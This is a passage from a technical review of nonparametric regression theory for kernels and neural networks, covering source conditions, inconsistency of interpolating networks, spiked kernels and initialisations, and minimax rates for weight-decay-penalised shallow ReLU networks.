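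| Zhou and colleagues | $\beta=r$ | 1 | exponent $\gamma$, as here |

The letter $\beta$ is the most likely to cause confusion because its meaning varies between papers. A theorem for $\beta=1$ concerns $r=1$ in Zhou and colleagues but $r=1/2$ in Liao and colleagues, and in the review $\beta$ describes the kernel rather than the target. Liao and colleagues also write $\alpha$ for the regularisation strength and $\lambda_j$ for the singular values. Cheng and colleagues use $t$ for the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so their bias factor $(1-\eta\mu)^{t/\eta}$ is the same as the factor $(1-\eta\mu)^t$ above, where $t$ is the number of steps.

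### Targets that satisfy no source condition

As $r$ approaches 0, the bound $\lambda^{2r}$ approaches a constant, which might suggest that consistency fails. It does not. Any square-integrable target has $\sum_jc_j^2<\infty$, and the squared bias splits at any index $i$ into

$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le\frac{\lambda^2}{\mu_i^2}\sum_{j\le i}c_j^2+\sum_{j>i}c_j^2.$$

The second sum is small when $i$ is large enough, and with $i$ fixed, the first term is small when $\lambda$ is small enough. So the bias goes to zero for every target in the span of the eigenfunctions, without any smoothness assumption.

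It can do so as slowly as one likes. At $\lambda=\mu_i$, ridge removes at least half of every coefficient from the $i$-th onwards, so

$$\mathcal E(f_{\mu_i})\ge\frac14\sum_{j\ge i}c_j^2.$$

For any sequence $\delta_1>\delta_2>\dots$ that tends to zero, a target with $c_j^2=\delta_j-\delta_{j+1}$ makes the sum on the right exactly $\delta_i$. With $\delta_j=1/\ln(j+2)$ and $\mu_j=j^{-2}$, the squared bias is at least 0.036 at $\lambda=10^{-6}$ and at least 0.018 at $\lambda=10^{-12}$, so making the penalty a million times weaker only halves the lower bound. This target does not satisfy the source condition for any positive $r$.

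For any fixed target, some $\lambda$ makes the regularisation bias small, but no single $\lambda$ does so for every target of unit length. A target with all its weight on an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is far below $\lambda$ has a squared bias close to 1. A source condition with a known $R$ rules out such targets, so one choice of $\lambda$ works for the whole class. Smoothness therefore matters more for obtaining a rate than for consistency. If a consistency theorem assumes $r>0$ only to control the regularisation bias, the assumption can usually be removed, but the theorem then no longer gives a sufficient sample size.

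## Wide networks fitted without regularisation

A wide network fitted by least squares without a penalty or early stopping can interpolate the sample, meaning that it passes through every response. Whether such a network can be consistent depends on its values between the sample points, and the published counterexamples differ in how much they prove about these values.

### Error at the sample points

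A small example comes from Zhan and Xia (2024), in *A General Framework of the Consistency for Large Neural Networks*. The target is zero, the noise is standard normal, and the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are fixed points in $[0,1]$. The estimator minimises the empirical squared error over networks $\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\sigma(x+b_k)$ with ReLU activation. Once $m\ge n+3$,

$$\mathbf E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat f(x_i)^2\Big]=1$$

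for every $n$. An interpolant has $\hat f(x_i)=Y_i$, and since the target is zero, $Y_i$ is pure noise with variance 1. The same holds for sigmoidal activations with $m\ge n$. Zhan and Xia conclude that over-parameterised networks need regularisation to be consistent, and their main theorems concern penalised networks.

The example does not establish that conclusion, because it measures error at the training inputs, while the L2 error averages over new ones. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. Two piecewise linear interpolants of the same data, both shallow ReLU networks, can have very different L2 errors. One joins neighbouring points by straight lines. On a segment with end values $u$ and $v$, its average square is $(u^2+uv+v^2)/3$, which has expectation 2/3, so its L2 error stays near 2/3 however large $n$ is. The other is zero except for a triangular spike of half-width $h$ at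 each sample point. Each spike has three kinks, so this network needs $3n$ neurons, and its expected L2 error is about $2nh/3$ if the spikes do not overlap. With $h=n^{-3}$, the probability of overlap goes to zero, and at $n=1{,}000$ the L2 error is about $7\times10^{-7}$. Both functions minimise the empirical error and have an expected squared error of 1 at the sample points.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that if the training error and the L2 error both go to zero, the average squared error from the target function at the sample points converges to the noise variance. For consistent interpolants, this rules out a familiar kind of proof, in which the error at the sample points and the L2 error stay within a constant factor of each other.

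### A worst case over distributions

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, give a counterexample for the L2 error itself. Their estimator is a weighted sum of many small logistic networks computed in parallel, and gradient descent trains all the weights. They first show that, for large $n$ and with probability at least $1-1/n$ over the initialisation, training brings the empirical error within $1/(n\log n)$ of the lowest value any function can reach. The result assumes bounded inputs, responses no larger than $n^2$, and distinct sample inputs at least $(n+1)^{-3}$ apart. The sizes are far from practical, since for $d=1$ and small networks with two hidden layers of two neurons, the theorem uses $n^{37}$ parallel networks and $2n^{97}$ steps.

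Their lower bound covers much more than this network. It applies to any estimator whose empirical error is within $\kappa_n$ of the minimum over all functions whenever the distinct sample inputs are separated as above, except on an event of probability $\pi_n$ in the estimator's own randomness. For every $n\ge10$ there is then a distribution with inputs in $[0,1]^d$, responses $\pm1$ and target zero such that

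$$\mathbf E\,\mathcal E(\hat f)\ge\frac15-n\kappa_n-\frac{\pi_n}{2}.$$

For the trained network this exceeds 1/6 once $n$ is above $10^{13}$. The threshold is this high because the term $n\kappa_n=1/\log n$ shrinks slowly. The zero function is smooth to every order, so the worst-case error over $(p,C)$-smooth targets also stays above 1/6 for every $p$ and $C$.

The distribution places the input uniformly on $n$ points along one axis. A new input then often coincides with a sample input, where a least-squares interpolant equals the mean of the $N$ responses observed there, and that mean has variance $1/N$. Since $N$ is approximately Poisson with mean 1, the expected L2 error is at least about

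$$\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{e^{-1}}{i!}\cdot\frac1i\approx0.48.$$

Near-minimisers lose at most half of this, apart from the terms $n\kappa_n$ and $\pi_n/2$, which supports the constant 1/5. (The last line of the printed proof, taken literally, gives only about 0.10.)

Spikes do not help here because new inputs land exactly on the old ones. If the inputs have a density, this happens with probability zero. Kohler and Krzyżak note that their theorem is compatible with earlier work by Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, who assume a density bounded above and below and obtain optimal rates with an interpolating method. The distribution also changes with $n$. For a fixed distribution on $K$ points, a least-squares interpolant averages more and more responses at each point, and its L2 error falls like $K/n$. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions at once, but not consistency for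 each one separately. It also does not apply to estimators whose empirical error stays more than $1/(5n)$ above the minimum, as the error of a penalised or early-stopped network normally does.

Networks that globally minimise the empirical error can behave well or badly on new data, so Kohler's later summary of the result, that such networks do not behave well, is too broad if it is meant to cover every minimiser under every distribution. *Global Minima of DNNs* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) constructs minimisers of both kinds for the same architecture, a ReLU network with at least $4dn$ neurons in the first hidden layer and $2n$ in the second (16,000 and 2,000 for $d=4$ and $n=1{,}000$). If the responses are bounded and the input distribution gives small cubes small probability, some interpolating networks are consistent, while others converge to $-f^*$, with an L2 error that approaches $4\int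 (f^*)^2d\rho$.

The construction starts from a histogram, which averages the responses within each cell of a grid, and adds a tiny box around each sample point to correct the value there. This gives the good version, which attains the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor for targets with Hölder smoothness $p\le1$. Flipping the sign of the histogram before adding the boxes gives the bad version. Both fit the data exactly, so good and bad interpolants can't be told apart by their training error, and consistency depends on which interpolant the training method selects. An explicit algorithm computes these networks in about $d^2n^2$ operations, but it is not gradient descent.

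### Interpolants of small norm

Kernel gradient flow run to convergence selects the interpolant with the smallest norm in the kernel's Hilbert space. The ridge calculation in the previous section suggests that this interpolant will estimate the target poorly, because when $\lambda$ falls to the order of the $n$-th eigenvalue $\mu_n$, the number of fitted coefficients reaches order $n$ and the noise no longer averages out.

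Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove this for inputs on a sphere and kernels that depend only on $x\cdot x'$ and have a Sobolev space as their Hilbert space. The ReLU NTK is one of them. If $\lambda$ is at most of order $\mu_n$ and the training time is at least of order $1/\mu_n$, the expected L2 error stays above a fixed multiple of the noise variance. For the NTK in $d$ dimensions, that means a $\lambda$ of order $n^{-d/(d-1)}$ or less. A penalty that is positive but this small is therefore no better than none. (According to Haas and colleagues, Lai and colleagues noted in 2023 that an earlier inconsistency result by Hu and colleagues relies on an unproven result.)

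The failure does not require exact interpolation. In a second theorem, Haas and colleagues consider kernels whose Hilbert space is a Sobolev space of order between $d/2$ and $3d/4$, with Gaussian noise. They show that, with probability approaching one, any function has L2 error of at least a constant times the noise variance if its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. The proof finds order $n$ sample points where the function is far from the target. Since the function cannot change quickly, it stays far from the target on a region of volume about $1/n$ around each point, and the errors on these regions add up to the lower bound.

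Early stopping avoids this because fitting noise takes time. With a fixed kernel, Park and colleagues show that gradient flow takes an expected time of at least order $n$ to fit a fixed share of the noise. The best stopping time in the previous section is of order $n^{1/(2r+\gamma)}$, which is $n^{2/3}$ at $r=\gamma=1/2$.

Li and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues showed that, in one dimension, interpolation with the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network gives approximately the straight-line interpolant. In the example above, this interpolant has an L2 error of about 2/3 of the noise variance. The literature calls overfitting tempered when the error levels off at a positive constant like this, benign when it goes to zero, and catastrophic when it diverges.

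Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, extend the result to norms that do not come from an inner product. Let the norm measure derivatives up to order $\tau$ through their $q$-th powers, with $\tau$ between $d/q$ and $1.5d/q$. With high probability, every interpolant whose norm is at most $A$ times the minimum satisfies

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\ge C A^{-qd/(\tau q-d)},$$

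where $C$ does not depend on $n$. A calculation with spikes shows where the exponent comes from. Let the target be zero and the sample points be about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and place a bump of radius $n^{-1/d}/R$ on each. Compared with $R=1$, the norm is larger by a factor $A=R^{(\tau q-d)/q}$, while the bumps fill a fraction of about $R^{-d}$ of the space, and $R^{-d}=A^{-qd/(\tau q-d)}$. Narrow spikes thus match the lower bound up to a constant. For $d=3$, $q=2$ and $\tau=2$ the exponent is $-6$, so an interpolant with twice the minimum norm could have a 64 times smaller error. A consistent interpolant needs a norm that grows faster than the minimum.

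Keeping the weights small does not solve the problem either. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Joshi and colleagues that shallow networks with one input overfit catastrophically in squared error when they interpolate noisy data with the smallest possible weight norm.

### Spikes in the kernel

The way out is to let the kernel change with $n$, so that spikes become cheap. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to a smooth kernel $\tilde k$:

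$$k_n(x,x')=\tilde k(x,x')+n\lambda\,g\Big(\frac{x-x'}{h}\Big),$$

where $g(0)=1$ and $g$ decays quickly. (Their main text writes the spike's height as the regularisation strength itself. The factor $n$ is needed to match the ridge formula.) The smallest-norm interpolant is $k_n(x,\mathbf X)\mathbf K_n^{-1}\mathbf Y$. If $h$ is much smaller than the distances between sample points, the spike contributes only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so $\mathbf K_n\approx\tilde{\mathbf K}+n\lambda I$. At a new input away from the sample points the spike contributes nothing, and the prediction is approximately

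$$\tilde k(x,\mathbf X)(\tilde{\mathbf K}+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf Y,$$

which is ridge regression with the smooth kernel and strength $\lambda$. At the $i$-th sample point, the spike adds $n\lambda$ times the $i$-th coefficient, which is exactly the residual that ridge regression leaves there. The interpolant is thus a ridge estimate plus one narrow correction per data point.

Haas and colleagues prove consistency when $\lambda\to0$ and $n\lambda^4\to\infty$, for any smooth kernel that can approximate all continuous functions. The responses must have a finite second moment, and the probability of a small ball must shrink at least as fast as a power of its radius, which excludes Kohler and Krzyżak's discrete distribution. For inputs with a bounded density, the spikes must be somewhat narrower than $n^{-2/d}$, the typical distance between the closest two sample points. With the right $\lambda$,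 the interpolant attains the rate $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ up to a factor $\log^2n$ for targets of Sobolev smoothness $p$.

So a method without a penalty can be consistent and even converge at nearly the optimal rate. But the height of the spike replaces the penalty as the quantity to tune. Choosing it requires the same knowledge of the target's smoothness as choosing $\lambda$ in ridge regression, and fitting the noise brings no statistical gain.

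### Spikes from the activation function

The ReLU NTK has no such spike. Its formula contains the average of $\sigma'(z)\sigma'(z')$ over random neurons, which for ReLU is the share of neurons active at both inputs. Without biases, this share falls linearly from 1/2 to 0 as the angle between the inputs grows from 0 to 180 degrees. A typical neuron is active on half the sphere, so a correction at one sample point also changes the predictions around it, and the kernel does not become narrower with more data.

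Haas and colleagues therefore add a small, fast oscillation to the activation:

$$\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)+\frac{\sqrt2}{\omega}\sin\Big(\omega z+\frac\pi4\Big).$$

The oscillation's height shrinks as the frequency $\omega$ grows, but its slope always reaches $\sqrt2$, and the NTK depends on slopes. For standard normal weights and large $\omega$, the average product of the oscillation's slopes at two inputs is approximately

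$$e^{-\omega^2\|x-x'\|^2/2},$$

a spike of height 1 and width about $1/\omega$. A change to the activation that is almost invisible in a plot can therefore add a sharp spike to the kernel.

They tested this on 15 points drawn uniformly from the unit circle, with the first coordinate as the target and noise of variance 0.25. The networks had one hidden layer of 20,000 neurons, zero output at initialisation, and a scaling that keeps training close to the NTK. With $\omega=100$, the oscillation has height 0.014. The plain ReLU network's test error rose as the network fitted the noise. The modified network interpolated quickly and came close to the optimal test error. When they kept its trained weights but removed the oscillation from the activation, the spikes disappeared, leaving a smooth estimate of the target.

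This is good evidence for the mechanism, but 15 points in two dimensions cannot establish a rate. The consistency theorem is about kernels, so it applies only to infinitely wide networks. Haas and colleagues say it is still unclear how to design such activations for more complex networks and data sets.

### Spikes from the initialisation

Park and colleagues prove consistency for finite-width networks with the ordinary ReLU by changing the starting weights instead of the activation. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the responses are bounded, and the target can be any bounded measurable function. A small share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights. Each of the others starts with weights and a bias that make it active only on a tiny cap around a random centre, so it affects at most one sample point if the points are well separated. The random initialisation does not depend on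 the data, though the size of the caps depends on $n$.

The kernel of this network again has a smooth part and a spike, and the ratio of their weights sets a ridge penalty. Gradient flow converges to approximately ridge regression with $\lambda=r_n/n$, plus spikes that contribute an L2 error of at most $na^{d-1}$, where $r_n$ is the relative height of the kernel's spike and $a$ is twice the radius of the caps. Consistency requires $r_n\to\infty$ and $r_n/n\to0$, with $a$ slightly below order $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. The training error and the L2 error then go to zero in probability, uniformly over all late training times. The network's weights also converge, and the limiting network interpolates the data and is consistent. If the target lies in the Hilbert space of the smooth part, $r_n=\sqrt n$ gives an L2 error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

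For this rate, the proof requires a width of order $n^8+n^{6+8/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is $10^{30}$ neurons for $d=3$ and $n=1{,}000$, and only about one in 30 million of them is not confined to a cap. The training time is of order $n^3$, also up to logarithmic factors. Park and colleagues also computed the corresponding kernel flow, without training a network, for $d=3$ and a linear target. Late in the flow, the mean L2 error over five samples fell from 14% of the noise variance at $n=250$ to 0.55% at $n=4{,}000$.

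All of these constructions build in the spikes explicitly, through the kernel, the activation or the starting weights. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such localised neurons from an initialisation that does not depend on $n$.

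## Shallow ReLU networks with a weight penalty

A penalty on the weights discourages narrow spikes. In one dimension, a triangular spike of height $|Y_i|$ and half-width $h$ needs slope changes that total $4|Y_i|/h$ in absolute value, and a ReLU network needs larger weights to make larger slope changes. Yang and Zhou (2023) used such a penalty in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* to prove nearly minimax rates for smooth targets at every sufficiently large width. Their theorems concern the exact minimiser of the penalised objective, and whether training finds it is a separate problem.

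### The variation norm

Let the inputs lie in the unit ball. Write $\tilde x=(x,1)$ and collect the inner weights and bias of the $k$-th neuron in one vector $u_k=(w_k,b_k)$. The network and its penalty are

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\,\sigma(u_k\cdot\tilde x),\qquad J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^m|a_k|\,\|u_k\|.$$

Since $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for $c>0$, any neuron can have an inner vector of length 1 if its outer weight absorbs the old length. $J$ is therefore the sum of the absolute outer weights of these normalised neurons. An infinitely wide network replaces the sum by an integral over the unit sphere,

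$$f(x)=\int\sigma(v\cdot\tilde x)\,d\mu(v),$$

where the signed measure $\mu$ gives the outer weight on each direction $v$. The variation norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal V}$ is the smallest total mass of any $\mu$ that represents $f$, and the variation space contains every function for which it is finite.

In one dimension the norm is, up to constant factors, the total change of slope plus the size of the linear part. The function $|x|$ has norm 2, because its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$. The interpolants in the previous section have much larger norms. Using spikes of half-width $n^{-3}$ gives a norm of order $n^4$, and joining noisy points by straight lines gives one of at least order $n^2$, since neighbouring points are only about $1/n$ apart. For a target with $p=1$, Yang and Zhou allow a norm of order $n^{1/3}$. At $n=1{,}000$, $n^{1/3}$ is 10, while $n^2$ is a million.

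### Why weight decay gives the same estimator

In practice people usually penalise the sum of all squared weights, which they call weight decay. The objective is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|Y_i-f_\theta(X_i)|^2+\frac\lambda2\sum_{k=1}^m\big(a_k^2+\|u_k\|^2\big).$$

Multiplying one neuron's outer weight $a_k$ by $c>0$ and dividing its inner vector $u_k$ by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, but the neuron's squared weights become $c^2a_k^2+\|u_k\|^2/c^2$. This sum is smallest at $c^2=\|u_k\|/|a_k|$, where it equals $2|a_k|\|u_k\|$. For example, a neuron with outer weight 8 and an inner vector of length 2 has squared weights $64+4=68$. Rescaling both to 4 reduces the sum to $16+16=32$, which is the minimum $2\cdot 8\cdot 2$.

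A minimiser of the weight-decay objective must be balanced in this way, since otherwise rescaling would lower the objective. So every weight-decay solution also minimises the objective with penalty $\lambda J(\theta)$, and every minimiser of that objective becomes a weight-decay solution after rescaling. The argument works only if the penalty includes the biases. In terms of the function, weight decay is a sum of absolute values, as in the lasso, although it looks like a ridge penalty. Unlike kernel ridge regression, the resulting estimator is not linear in the responses.

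### The smoothness threshold

Whether a smooth target has finite variation norm depends on its smoothness relative to the dimension, as Yang and Zhou showed in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow $ReLU^k$ neural networks* (2023). If $p>(d+3)/2$, all functions in the unit ball of the Hölder class have variation norm below one common constant. If $p<(d+3)/2$, some may have infinite norm, but for every allowed norm $B$ the variation space contains a function within

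$$C\,B^{-2p/(d+3-2p)}$$

of the target at all inputs. At exactly $p=(d+3)/2$, Yang and Zhou suspect that the norm is finite, but they proved only that the distance falls exponentially in $B^2$.

The threshold is 3.5 for $d=4$ and 21.5 for $d=40$, so it rises with dimension much as the threshold for the NTK's Hilbert space does. Below it, the comparison argument applies with $a=2p/(d+3-2p)$ and $k=1$. It gives

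$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le C\lambda^{4p/(d+3+2p)},\qquad B\ \text{of order}\ \lambda^{-(d+3-2p)/(d+3+2p)}.$$

For $d=4$ and $p=2$, the regularisation bias is of order $\lambda^{8/11}$ and the balancing norm is of order $\lambda^{-3/11}$. If the target has finite variation norm, the bias is at most $\lambda\|f^*\|_{\mathcal V}$.

Limiting the network's width also adds error. Yang and Zhou bound the distance between a Hölder target and the best network of width $m$ and norm $B$ by a constant times the larger of $m^{-p/d}$ and $B^{-2p/(d+3-2p)}$. For targets in the variation space, the width term is $m^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$.

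### The two theorems

Yang and Zhou assume bounded responses and inputs in the unit ball, with no condition on the input distribution. The estimator minimises the empirical error over networks with $J(\theta)\le B$, and then cuts off its predictions at the bound on the responses. With probability approaching one, its L2 error has the following orders, up to a factor $\log n$:

| Target | L2 error | Norm bound $B$ | Width at least |
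|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder, $p<(d+3)/2$ | $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ | $n^{(d+3-2p)/(2d+4p)}$ | $n^{d/(2p+d)}$ |
| Variation norm at most 1 | $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ | constant, at least 1 | $n^{d/(2d+3)}$ |

Both rates are minimax optimal for their classes, up to the logarithmic factor. The theorems place no upper limit on the width, so they cover over-parameterised networks, including infinitely wide ones.

For $d=4$ and $p=2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the norm bound is $n^{3/16}$, and the width must be at least of order $n^{1/2}$. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, the norm bound is about 13 and the minimum width is about 1,000 neurons. A network of that width has about 6,000 weights. Networks become over-parameterised at around 167,000 neurons, and the same bound holds at both widths.

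To find the matching $\lambda$, set the balancing norm $\lambda^{-3/11}$ equal to the norm bound $n^{3/16}$. This gives $\lambda=n^{-11/16}$, and the bias $\lambda^{8/11}$ is then $n^{-1/2}$, the same as the rate. Yang and Zhou's theorem for the penalised estimator takes

$$\lambda\ \text{of order}\ n^{-(d+3+2p)/(2d+4p)}\log n,$$

which is $n^{-11/16}\log n$ here, so the two agree except for the logarithm. They obtain the same rates and minimum widths as for the constrained estimator. In the variation space, $\lambda$ is of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n$.

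Smoothness above the threshold does not improve these bounds further. With $d=4$ and $p=8$, the theorem for the variation space gives the rate $n^{-7/11}$, whereas the minimax rate for the Hölder class is $n^{-4/5}$. This resembles the saturation of ridge regression, but it is a limit of the upper bound, and Yang and Zhou do not prove that the estimator itself converges this slowly.

The assumptions here leave the input distribution free, so they cover the counterexample in the previous section. Kohler and Krzyżak's bad distributions have bounded responses, a zero target and inputs on one axis of the unit cube. Since the constants depend only on $d$, $p$ and the bound on the responses, the penalised network's error goes to zero even when the distribution changes with $n$.

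Consistency alone needs less than Hölder smoothness. An intermediate step in the proof bounds the L2 error by a constant times

$$\inf_g\sup_x|g(x)-f^*(x)|^2+n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}B^{2d/(2d+3)}\log(nB),$$

where $g$ ranges over the networks allowed. Shallow networks can approximate any continuous function on the ball. So if the width goes to infinity and $B=n^c$ with $0<c<(d+3)/(2d)$, both terms go to zero for every continuous target.

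### Why the bound does not grow with width

The estimation error depends on how well the allowed networks can imitate noise. Let $\eta_i=Y_i-f^*(X_i)$ be the noise, let $\|\cdot\|_n$ be the root mean square over the sample inputs, and let $g$ be an allowed network close to the target. Since $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical error in the class,

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2\le\|g-f^*\|_n^2+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\big(\hat f(X_i)-g(X_i)\big).$$

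A crude bound on the last term is its largest value over all networks with norm at most $B$. This is of order $B/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and is already independent of the width.

However, $\hat f-g$ is a small function if the estimator is any good, and small functions can't match much noise. Local Rademacher complexity makes use of this. It is the expected largest average of $\pm f(X_i)$, with random signs, over the functions in a class with $\|f\|_n\le\delta$. Yang and Zhou show that for variation norm at most $B$ it is at most of order

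$$\frac{\delta^{3/(d+3)}B^{d/(d+3)}}{\sqrt n},$$

again up to logarithms, and that the same bound holds for the noise. The estimation error is of order $\delta^2$ at the radius where this expression equals $\delta^2$, so

$$\delta^2=n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}B^{2d/(2d+3)}.$$

The width drops out because a network with a small norm is close to a narrow one. Any function with norm at most $B$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a network with about $(B/\varepsilon)^{2d/(d+3)}$ neurons and the same norm bound. For $d=4$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is about 14 neurons, ignoring constants, even if the original has a billion. To cover the whole class up to error $\varepsilon$, it is enough to list the narrow networks on a fine grid of weights. The logarithm of the number required is of order $(B/\varepsilon)^{2d/(d+3)}$, up to another logarithm. A standard argument adds up the square roots of these values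 over all scales below $\delta$:

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^\delta\Big(\frac Bt\Big)^{d/(d+3)}dt=\frac{d+3}{3}\cdot\frac{\delta^{3/(d+3)}B^{d/(d+3)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Yang and Zhou's earlier paper used the crude bound for over-parameterised networks. Balancing $B/\sqrt n$ against the squared approximation error $B^{-4p/(d+3-2p)}$ gives a rate of only $n^{-2p/(d+3+2p)}$, and $n^{-1/2}$ for the variation space. For $d=4$ and $p=2$, the old rate is $n^{-4/11}$ and the new one is $n^{-1/2}$. With a million observations, these rates are 0.0066 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

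The penalised estimator needs an extra step because its norm $J$ is not bounded in advance. Comparing the estimator with the zero function gives only $J\le C/\lambda$. In the example this bound is of order $n^{11/16}$, ignoring the logarithm, but a bound of order $n^{3/16}$ is needed. Yang and Zhou fix a norm $R$ of the right order and choose $\lambda\ge8\delta^2/R$, where $\delta$ is the radius for norm $R$. If the norm of $\hat f$ exceeds $R$, shrinking $\hat f-g$ by the factor $R/J$ brings it back into the class where the noise bound applies. When $\hat f-g$ is small enough, the noise term is then at most $4\delta^2J/R\le\lambda J/2$, which is half of the penalty. A similar argument covers larger differences, and it follows that the norm of $\hat f$ is of order $R$.

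### Where the network beats a kernel

On Hölder classes the penalised network has no rate advantage over kernel methods, which also attain $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, at least on the Sobolev version of these classes. This does not carry over to the variation space. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, describe that space through the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes. In this representation, after a suitable filter, the second derivative of one ReLU neuron is a point mass at the neuron's direction and offset. The absolute masses add up to $\sum_k|a_k|\|w_k\|$, the penalty without the biases. Parhi and Nowak prove that the variation space consists of exactly the functions for which this total is finite, with an equivalent norm once affine functions get a norm of their own.

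The space contains all functions with $d+1$ square-integrable derivatives. It also contains much rougher functions that vary in only a few directions, such as $g(w\cdot x)$, where the one-variable function $g$ needs just two derivatives. A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot exploit this structure well.

Parhi and Nowak made the comparison precise with a lower bound for linear methods, whose predictions are linear in the responses. Kernel ridge regression with a fixed $\lambda$ is one, and so is kernel gradient flow stopped at a fixed time. For the worst target with bounded variation norm, no linear method has an L2 error below order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. They also proved the upper bound $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, up to logarithms, for the least-squares fit over the whole infinite-width space with Gaussian noise. Here are the two rates at a million observations, without constants or logarithms:

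| $d$ | Penalised network | Best linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000016 | 0.000032 |
| 4 | 0.00015 | 0.0027 |
| 40 | 0.00078 | 0.38 |

The network's exponent stays above 1/2 in every dimension. However, the constants depend on $d$ in a way that neither paper derives, and a target's variation norm may grow quickly with dimension, so the exponents in the table do not predict actual errors. The gap in exponents still matters for training, because a wide network in the kernel regime approximates a linear method and has the slower rate in the worst case.

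Wang and Lin (2021), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that Parhi and Nowak's minimiser can have fewer neurons than data points, so the rate gives no information about over-parameterisation. This objection is only partly fair, because Parhi and Nowak show that weight decay on any network with at least $n-(d+1)$ neurons (plus an unpenalised affine function) solves the same infinite-width problem. Their guarantee therefore also covers very wide networks, but it lacks the smaller minimum width that Yang and Zhou provide.

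Wang and Lin's own result, whose first version had the title *Harmless Overparametrization in Two-layer Neural Networks*, holds for every width and every global minimiser with the penalty $\lambda J(\theta)$. Let $V$ be the target's norm and $s^2$ the noise variance. The L2 error is at most of order

$$V^2m^{-(d+3)/d}+(s^2+V^2)\min\Big(\frac{md\log n}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\Big).$$

Beyond a width of about $\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$, the second term stays constant while the first keeps falling, so extra neurons do no harm. With $d=6$, $n=1{,}000$ and $V=s=1$, the expression is 0.44 at width 3, rises to 0.50 at width 5 and falls to 0.41 for very wide networks. Wang and Lin interpret this as the "double descent" observed in experiments with large networks.

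That reading is doubtful, because the error need not peak where an upper bound does. The peak in this bound occurs where the proof switches from counting neurons to using the norm. At large widths the bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. Yang and Zhou's rate for the same penalty is $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ at every width above $n^{d/(2d+3)}$, with no second descent. The exponents differ by $3/(4d+6)$, which is 0.14 for $d=4$ and 0.018 for $d=40$.

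### Reaching the global minimum

As with Schmidt-Hieber's estimator, these rates still hold if the trained network's objective exceeds the global minimum by no more than the rate itself. For $d=4$, $p=2$ and a million observations, this is a gap of about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Coming within a constant factor of the minimum does not guarantee consistency, because the noise keeps the objective away from zero. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the target has mean square 0.5. For large $n$, the minimum is about 1 and the zero function gives an objective of about 1.5. The zero function is therefore within a factor of two of the minimum for all large $n$, but its L2 error stays at 0.5.

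One way to find the exact minimum is to rewrite the problem as a convex one. A neuron's activation pattern is the set of sample inputs at which it is active. Two neurons with the same pattern and outer weights of the same sign can be merged by multiplying each inner vector by the absolute value of its outer weight and adding the results. This does not change the fitted values. By the triangle inequality, it never increases the penalty, and it reduces the penalty unless the two vectors are parallel. An optimal network therefore needs at most one neuron per pattern and sign. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's output at the sample inputs is linear in its weights.

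Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, list all the patterns that can occur, $j=1,\dots,P$. Let $D_{ij}=1$ if pattern $j$ includes the $i$-th input and $D_{ij}=0$ otherwise. In the scaling used here, their convex problem is to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(Y_i-\sum_{j=1}^PD_{ij}\,(v_j-z_j)\cdot\tilde X_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^P\big(\|v_j\|+\|z_j\|\big),$$

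where $v_j$ and $z_j$ stand for neurons with positive and negative outer weights. Linear constraints make sure that both have pattern $j$: their products with $\tilde X_i$ must be at least zero where $D_{ij}=1$ and at most zero elsewhere. Each non-zero $v_j$ turns into a neuron with inner vector $v_j/\sqrt{\|v_j\|}$ and outer weight $\sqrt{\|v_j\|}$. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the minimum equals that of the weight-decay objective once the width reaches a number $m^*\le n+1$. A network with more than $n+1$ neurons can thus do no better than one with $n+1$.

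The difficulty is the number of patterns. With a bias, there are at most $2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$ of them, and standard solvers take a time of order $n^{3(d+1)}$ for fixed $d$:

| $d$ | Bound on patterns at $n=1{,}000$ | Order of solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $n^6$ |
| 2 | 1 million | $n^9$ |
| 4 | 83 billion | $n^{15}$ |
| 40 | $10^{72}$ | $n^{123}$ |

The estimator can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed dimension, but at $d=4$ doubling the sample size multiplies the bound on the computing time by 32,768. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that assuming sparse weights greatly reduces the number of patterns, though this assumption changes the class of networks.

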